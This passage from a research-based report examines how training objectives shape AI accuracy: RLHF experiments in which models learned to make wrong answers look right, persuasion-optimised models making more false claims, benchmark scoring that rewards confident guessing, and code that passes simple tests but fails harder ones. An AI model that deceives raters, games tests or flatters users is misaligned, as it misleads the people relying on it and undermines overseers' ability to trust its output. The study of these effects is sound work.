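The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three experiments, but the trained models became better at making errors look right. One invented statistics about academic publishing, which a judge cited as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read but often passed every test the judges thought to run.

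In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, but the code cut them to about 480. In a check using GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The code gave the reward model none of the story. The model in training therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could only teach the model to argue more persuasively.

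The critics then repeated the experiment based on Chatbot Arena votes, but used the full stories and a newer model, which they told to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than chance.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three experiments and did not hire human judges. The judges in the original study had the full stories, and the trained models still fooled them more often, so this finding still holds. But the size of the effect is probably a poor guide to normal training, in which developers would try to give the model enough information to answer.

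Wen and colleagues also found that rewarding true correctness made models more accurate and much less misleading. Together, these results suggest that training on approval favours convincing errors when the source of the reward cannot check the facts. This could easily happen with a real assistant, because a rater who has three minutes to check an answer against a 40-page contract is in much the same position as a reward model that was not given the story.

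### Persuasion and accuracy

An objective that rewards changing people's minds can also make answers less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss British political issues with 76,977 adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation. A language model checked 466,769 factual claims the models made, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers.

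For some conversations, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion, and used it to pick the highest-scoring of at least 12 drafts at each turn. With open models, this increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

Instructions to argue with facts and evidence had a larger effect on accuracy. They were the most persuasive of the eight sets of instructions tested, but they reduced the share of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI had changed the model's training between the two versions but did not disclose how, so the comparison cannot identify the cause.

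The false claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims, true or false. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. A user in the most persuasive conditions would therefore have read between six and seven false claims, instead of about one. Accuracy may fall because a model that must keep producing evidence runs out of accurate claims to make.

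Greater persuasiveness did not always mean lower accuracy. Training open models to imitate successful conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate, but not significantly more persuasive. The experiments rewarded models for changing people's opinions, whereas developers of general assistants usually reward them for gaining users' approval, so the experiments are most relevant to assistants that people use for campaigning or sales.

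### Why guessing pays

An assistant can also give a false answer when there is nobody to please or persuade. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that a model presents as fact, by comparing the model to a student in an exam. When the researchers asked one leading model three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date each time.

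This kind of error starts in pretraining. A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern links a person's name to a birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will invent at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this.

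Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting doubt. It should therefore guess, however unsure it is. Taking away points for errors changes this:

average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × L

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If L is 1, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so "I don't know" scores better. Answering scores better only when the chance of being right is greater than L ÷ (1 + L).

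| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score with a 20% chance | Average score with an 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting doubt. In the tenth, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower under the rubric than a fair answer with invented details. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a benchmark can act as an objective even if no model trains on its questions.

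The peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. But o4-mini ranked slightly higher by the share of all questions answered correctly.

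The researchers also tried a simple remedy on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced both errors and correct answers, so ordinary scoring would discourage a developer from using it. When the prompt stated a penalty for errors and the scoring applied it, the remedy improved every model's score. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero under penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

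Users often cannot recognise a guess from its wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested several models, and 75% of their wrong answers expressed no doubt. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. A rater who relies on tone will therefore miss most errors and may reward the model for sounding sure.

The arithmetic proves that ordinary scoring favours guessing, but not that this causes most of the false answers people see. The experiment on the four models changed the prompts and scoring but not the training, so measuring the effect would require comparing models trained with and without a penalty for errors. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI at the time, and the company has some interest in an explanation that puts much of the blame on the whole field's tests. But anyone can check the scoring rules of public benchmarks.

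### Rewards for answers that a computer can check

Some objectives directly reward accuracy. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one, and in coding, it can run the model's code on test cases. The model gets no reward for a wrong answer, even if its explanation is appealing.

Training of this kind can also teach a model to work things out instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. DeepSeek-R1, a related model whose developers used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, went through the word letter by letter and correctly counted 1.

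But an automatic check can be too easy to pass. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, programs had to pass only the two simplest tests to earn the reward, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else also favours guessing, as the benchmarks do. It makes the model's answers correct more often but does not reward the model for expressing uncertainty.

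According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, OpenAI said in 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. These are the company's own measurements, and they are relative, so they do not show how many errors remain. The second figure may also exaggerate the improvement, because a new model will usually do better on questions that were chosen for an older model's mistakes.

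A model that knows more can still guess too often. The website Live in the Future reports 2026 results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the test's hallucination rate is roughly the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. The rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all the questions correctly, so it must have answered about 37% wrongly and declined few. These figures come from a secondary source, and all three models have successors, but the results show why a developer should report errors and refusals as well as correct answers.

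### Advice and contested questions

Many requests for advice contain something that a program or an expert can check. A reward could penalise an assistant for accepting the bread-stall owner's $9,500 figure. But no answer key can settle whether she will sell 60 loaves a day, or whether she should give up a secure job to try. On such questions, developers have to rely largely on ratings from people or automated judges, which brings back the incentives to agree and to convince.

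Some preference datasets favour the more agreeable answer when users make claims about their own actions or work that nobody can check. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a margin in favour of that answer of 8.6 points in HH-RLHF and 7.9 in Chatbot Arena, but −1.5 in Community Alignment. Some of this agreement may have been reasonable, since nobody could show that the users were wrong, but a reward model could still learn the "agreement is good" heuristic from it.

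Better results in mathematics do not guarantee better advice. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained kept their arithmetic scores but gave more wrong medical answers, and the researchers found early signs that these models endorsed users too readily in personal matters. A more capable model can also be less accurate when its task is to persuade. In one of the political persuasion experiments, fact-checking found more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims inaccurate, while the rate for the much older GPT-3.5 was about 13 percentage points lower. Both models are now old, and the researchers had told them to persuade, so these figures do not describe how current assistants answer ordinary political questions.

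A penalty for errors is also harder to set for advice than for a quiz. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how many people a lift can carry. The right penalty for an overconfident sales forecast depends on how much the bread-stall owner could lose, which the developer does not know. A rubric could still give credit for separating what is known from what is uncertain. The best answer would then correct her revenue figure, warn her that she would lose money even if she sold 60 loaves a day, and suggest a trial weekend to see whether she can sell that many.
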